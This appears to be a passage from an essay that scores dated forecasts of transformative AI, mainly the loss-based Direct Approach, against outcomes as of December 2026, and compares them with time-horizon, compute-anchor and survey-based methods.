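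Todd had expected no large effects on output or employment by now, and finds none. People were using AI for 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, more than the 4% that most forecasters had predicted, but still a small share. The commentator Richard Hanania accepts that those who predicted rapid gains in AI's abilities were right. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, he argues that this makes the missing growth and job losses more puzzling. Official figures may miss some of the effect. One commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* runs a small business that has replaced several graphic designers, translators and customer support workers with AI. These workers were all contractors, and the commenter believed that cancelled contracts don't appear in employment statistics.

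Barnett's 2023 article contains a partial answer to Hanania's puzzle. He estimated that all the AI hardware in the world could do at most 10^22 FLOP per second. A human brain does perhaps 10^15, so even with software as efficient as a brain, that hardware could have run only about 10 million human-equivalent workers, against a labour force of about three billion. Epoch AI now puts the largest single data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 chips. By Barnett's conversion that is 6 × 10^21 FLOP per second, or six million workers. One data centre now has more than half the capacity Barnett estimated for the whole world, but matching the labour force would take about 500 of them. A model can therefore reach a research threshold years before there is enough hardware for it to transform the economy.

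### Scoring the dated predictions

Most of the dates that forecasters derived from loss have not yet passed.

| Forecast | Date given | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Barnett, 2021 | June 2022 (median), December 2024 (mean) | Past, but nobody can settle it as stated |
| Epoch's web page | 10% chance by 2025 | Past, without transformative AI |
| Finnveden, 2020 | About 2025–2030, implied | Partly borne out |
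| Gwern, 2020 | 2027 or 2038 | Not yet due |
| Shen and colleagues, 2017 | 2027–2037 | Not yet due |
| Epoch's web page | 2029 (median) | Open |
| Interactive model, 2023 and 2024 | 2036 and 2033 (medians) | Open |
| Epoch's notebook, published and corrected constants | 2054 and 2044 (medians) | Open |

Nobody can check Barnett's 2021 forecast as he stated it, because nobody has measured the entropy of the texts he used. Read more loosely, as a forecast that language models would write as well as people by about 2025, it looks good, because GPT-4.5 passed for human in conversation that year. But this is weak evidence for extrapolating loss in a straight line, since he chose a threshold that GPT-3 had already met on web text.

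Gwern's threshold was 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute, or about 7 × 10^29 FLOP. His date of 2027 assumed that the compute of the largest runs would double every 3.4 months. A run of 10^27 FLOP uses about 3,200 times GPT-3's compute, so the doubling time since 2020 has been closer to six and a half months, and physical compute is 700 times below his threshold. However, he left out algorithmic progress. Six years of progress at Ho and colleagues' rate multiply effective compute by about 480, to 5 × 10^29 FLOP in 2020 terms, just below his threshold. If he had estimated both factors correctly, he would have arrived at almost the same date. This comparison doesn't show whether any model will have half of GPT-3's loss, and developers don't publish the comparable losses needed to check.

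For his later date, 2038, he assumed a budget of $1 billion and that the cost of a given level of performance would halve every 16 months. Developers have already reached roughly that budget, and the cost has fallen faster than he assumed, so 2038 now looks too late for the compute he had in mind.

Finnveden expected near-maximum scores on GPT-3's benchmarks to require at least three orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3, and more likely five or six. Astra's training run used three and a half orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3's, or about six more in effective compute. Astra scores 96% on GPQA Diamond, whose graduate-level science questions are much harder than the tests Finnveden plotted. He also expected that a model at this level would not automate most of the economy, and so far he has been right.

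Epoch's 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025 is the only probability in the table whose date has passed. Transformative AI did not arrive, but this counts only slightly against the model, which assigned a 90% chance to that outcome. A forecaster who gave transformative AI a 1% chance would have assigned 99% to the same outcome, so the result favours that forecaster by only 1.1 to 1. The median of 2029 will be a stronger test. If transformative AI in Barnett's economic sense has not arrived by the end of 2030, the model will have assigned that outcome a 43% chance, and the notebook with its original constants will have assigned it 90%.

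Other forecasters' records suggest that errors are likely to be underestimates. Todd scored 18 months of predictions and found that nearly everyone had expected AI's abilities to improve less than they did. Superforecasters and the public were the least accurate, AI experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies expected slightly too much. Todd had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it scored 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had also given AI a 7% chance of solving a major open problem by the end of 2027.

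Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. He also underestimated how quickly scores grow when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, where going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. Neither mistake has a direct equivalent in the Direct Approach, which forecasts from inputs. It still forecast slower progress in mathematical ability than occurred, because developers improved models in ways that don't show in the loss. Todd's forecasts about the wider economy were more accurate than his forecasts about mathematics, so a record of underestimating ability is no reason to expect economic transformation sooner.

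### Barnett's own forecast

In the May 2023 article, Barnett described the Direct Approach as a complement to other models, particularly Cotra's. He thought it gave significant evidence that fewer than 10^35 FLOP, with 2022 algorithms, would be enough for a model to pass for human in texts longer than a scientific paper. He had already suggested correcting for the simplicity of the internet text behind the Chinchilla law by adding, for example, two orders of magnitude to the estimate, because scaling exponents seemed to him similar across kinds of data.

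His forecast was much later than the interactive model's, with a median of 2045, although the single most likely year was 2029. He gave transformative AI an 18% chance of arriving before 2030 and a 78% chance before 2100. Without regulation, war or other large disruptions, he expected it within 15 years. The rest of the delay came from those disruptions and from doubt about the model. He also lowered the probability of early dates because robotics had made little progress and most of the world's labour is at least partly physical.

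He put the chance of transformative AI within four years at about 1%, partly because a chip factory takes about three years to build. That period ends in May 2027, and he will almost certainly have been right. Although he is one of the method's two inventors, he gave much less weight to early dates than Epoch's web page, which shows a 57% chance by 2030. He was forecasting explosive growth, whereas the web page estimates when somebody could afford the training run.

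### What other methods measure

Other forecasters face the same problem of relating compute to ability, but they put different quantities on the vertical axis.

| Method | What it uses in place of loss | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's Bio Anchors | Compute compared with that of brains and evolution | 2052 (median) |
| Davidson's takeoff model | Share of cognitive tasks that AI can do | 2043 (median for full automation) |
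| Time-horizon extrapolation | Length of software tasks that AI can complete | One-month tasks in 2029 |
| AI Futures model | Time horizon, converted into effective compute | Depends on the settings |
| Epoch's GATE model | Share of economic tasks that AI can do | Depends on the settings |
| Expert survey | Researchers' judgment | 2047 (median for machines better than people at every task) |

In Davidson's model and GATE, automation proceeds gradually, so neither has a single threshold at which AI becomes transformative. Partial automation can also raise investment or speed up research in these models. Barnett ran Davidson's model with its default settings and got full automation in about 2040. When he switched off the effects of partial automation, the date moved to 2053.

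The time horizon is the strongest alternative to loss as a measure. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a range of software tasks and finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. Between 2019 and 2025 this length doubled about every seven months. Time horizon has an obvious meaning and, unlike loss, has no floor. It also captures the benefits of reinforcement learning, because METR tests finished systems. But a forecaster still has to decide which length would be transformative, and the tasks are all software. The measure might also rise very steeply as systems become able to do almost any task, even if research had not sped up, because a system that could do every task would by definition have an unlimited horizon.

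Whitfill and colleagues assume that the time horizon depends on effective training compute and that algorithms improve through experiments, which also take compute. If ideas get harder to find at a steady rate, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency eventually becomes proportional to that of experimental compute. When experimental and training compute grow together, halving their growth rate then halves the growth rate of the time horizon too.

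They applied this to OpenAI's projections, in which compute grows more slowly after about 2028. A system that completes one-month tasks half the time then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and one that completes them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than the simple trend implies. The delay is longer for longer tasks and stricter reliability requirements because more of the progress has to happen after compute growth slows. Slower compute growth delays the higher thresholds in Epoch's model for the same reason.

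In Epoch's central case, growth in physical compute drops from 0.69 to 0.22 orders of magnitude a year around 2030, but algorithmic progress doesn't slow. If it slowed in the same proportion, it would fall from 0.27 to 0.09 orders of magnitude a year, and at the resulting 2030–2033 growth rate, a tenfold increase in effective compute would take more than three years instead of two. The argument for such a slowdown depends on compute being what limits research. If labour is the real limit and AI researchers can replace human ones, algorithmic progress could instead speed up without more compute, as the paper acknowledges.

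Whitfill and colleagues use loss only to test their theory. They compared the time horizons of models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. On logarithmic axes, straight lines with a single slope explained 91% of the variation. But Meta had trained all its Llama models on the same text, so the larger ones had too little data for their compute. Whitfill and colleagues therefore calculated each model's loss from the Chinchilla law and replaced its actual compute with the least compute that would give the same loss. This raised the variation explained to 95%. Loss works well here for comparing training runs, and they didn't have to decide what loss counts as human-level.

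Epoch AI now tracks ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. The index reflects improvements that training loss misses, but no score on it corresponds to human-level ability, and unlike the loss gap, it has no formula for calculating one.

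Sarma and colleagues find that prediction markets and compute-based models now centre on the 2030s, while the median in the survey of AI researchers is still 2047. That median had moved 13 years earlier in one year. The same researchers expected the full automation of labour only in 2116, so the date depends heavily on the question asked. Sarma and colleagues treat the shift towards earlier dates as a stronger signal because it appears across independent methods. But the methods are not fully independent, because Davidson's model, the AI Futures model and Epoch's models all project effective compute, often from the same Epoch estimates. An error in the rate of algorithmic progress would therefore shift all their forecasts together. Sarma and colleagues also warn that the field has few resolved forecasts to learn from and that its most influential models lack independent validation.
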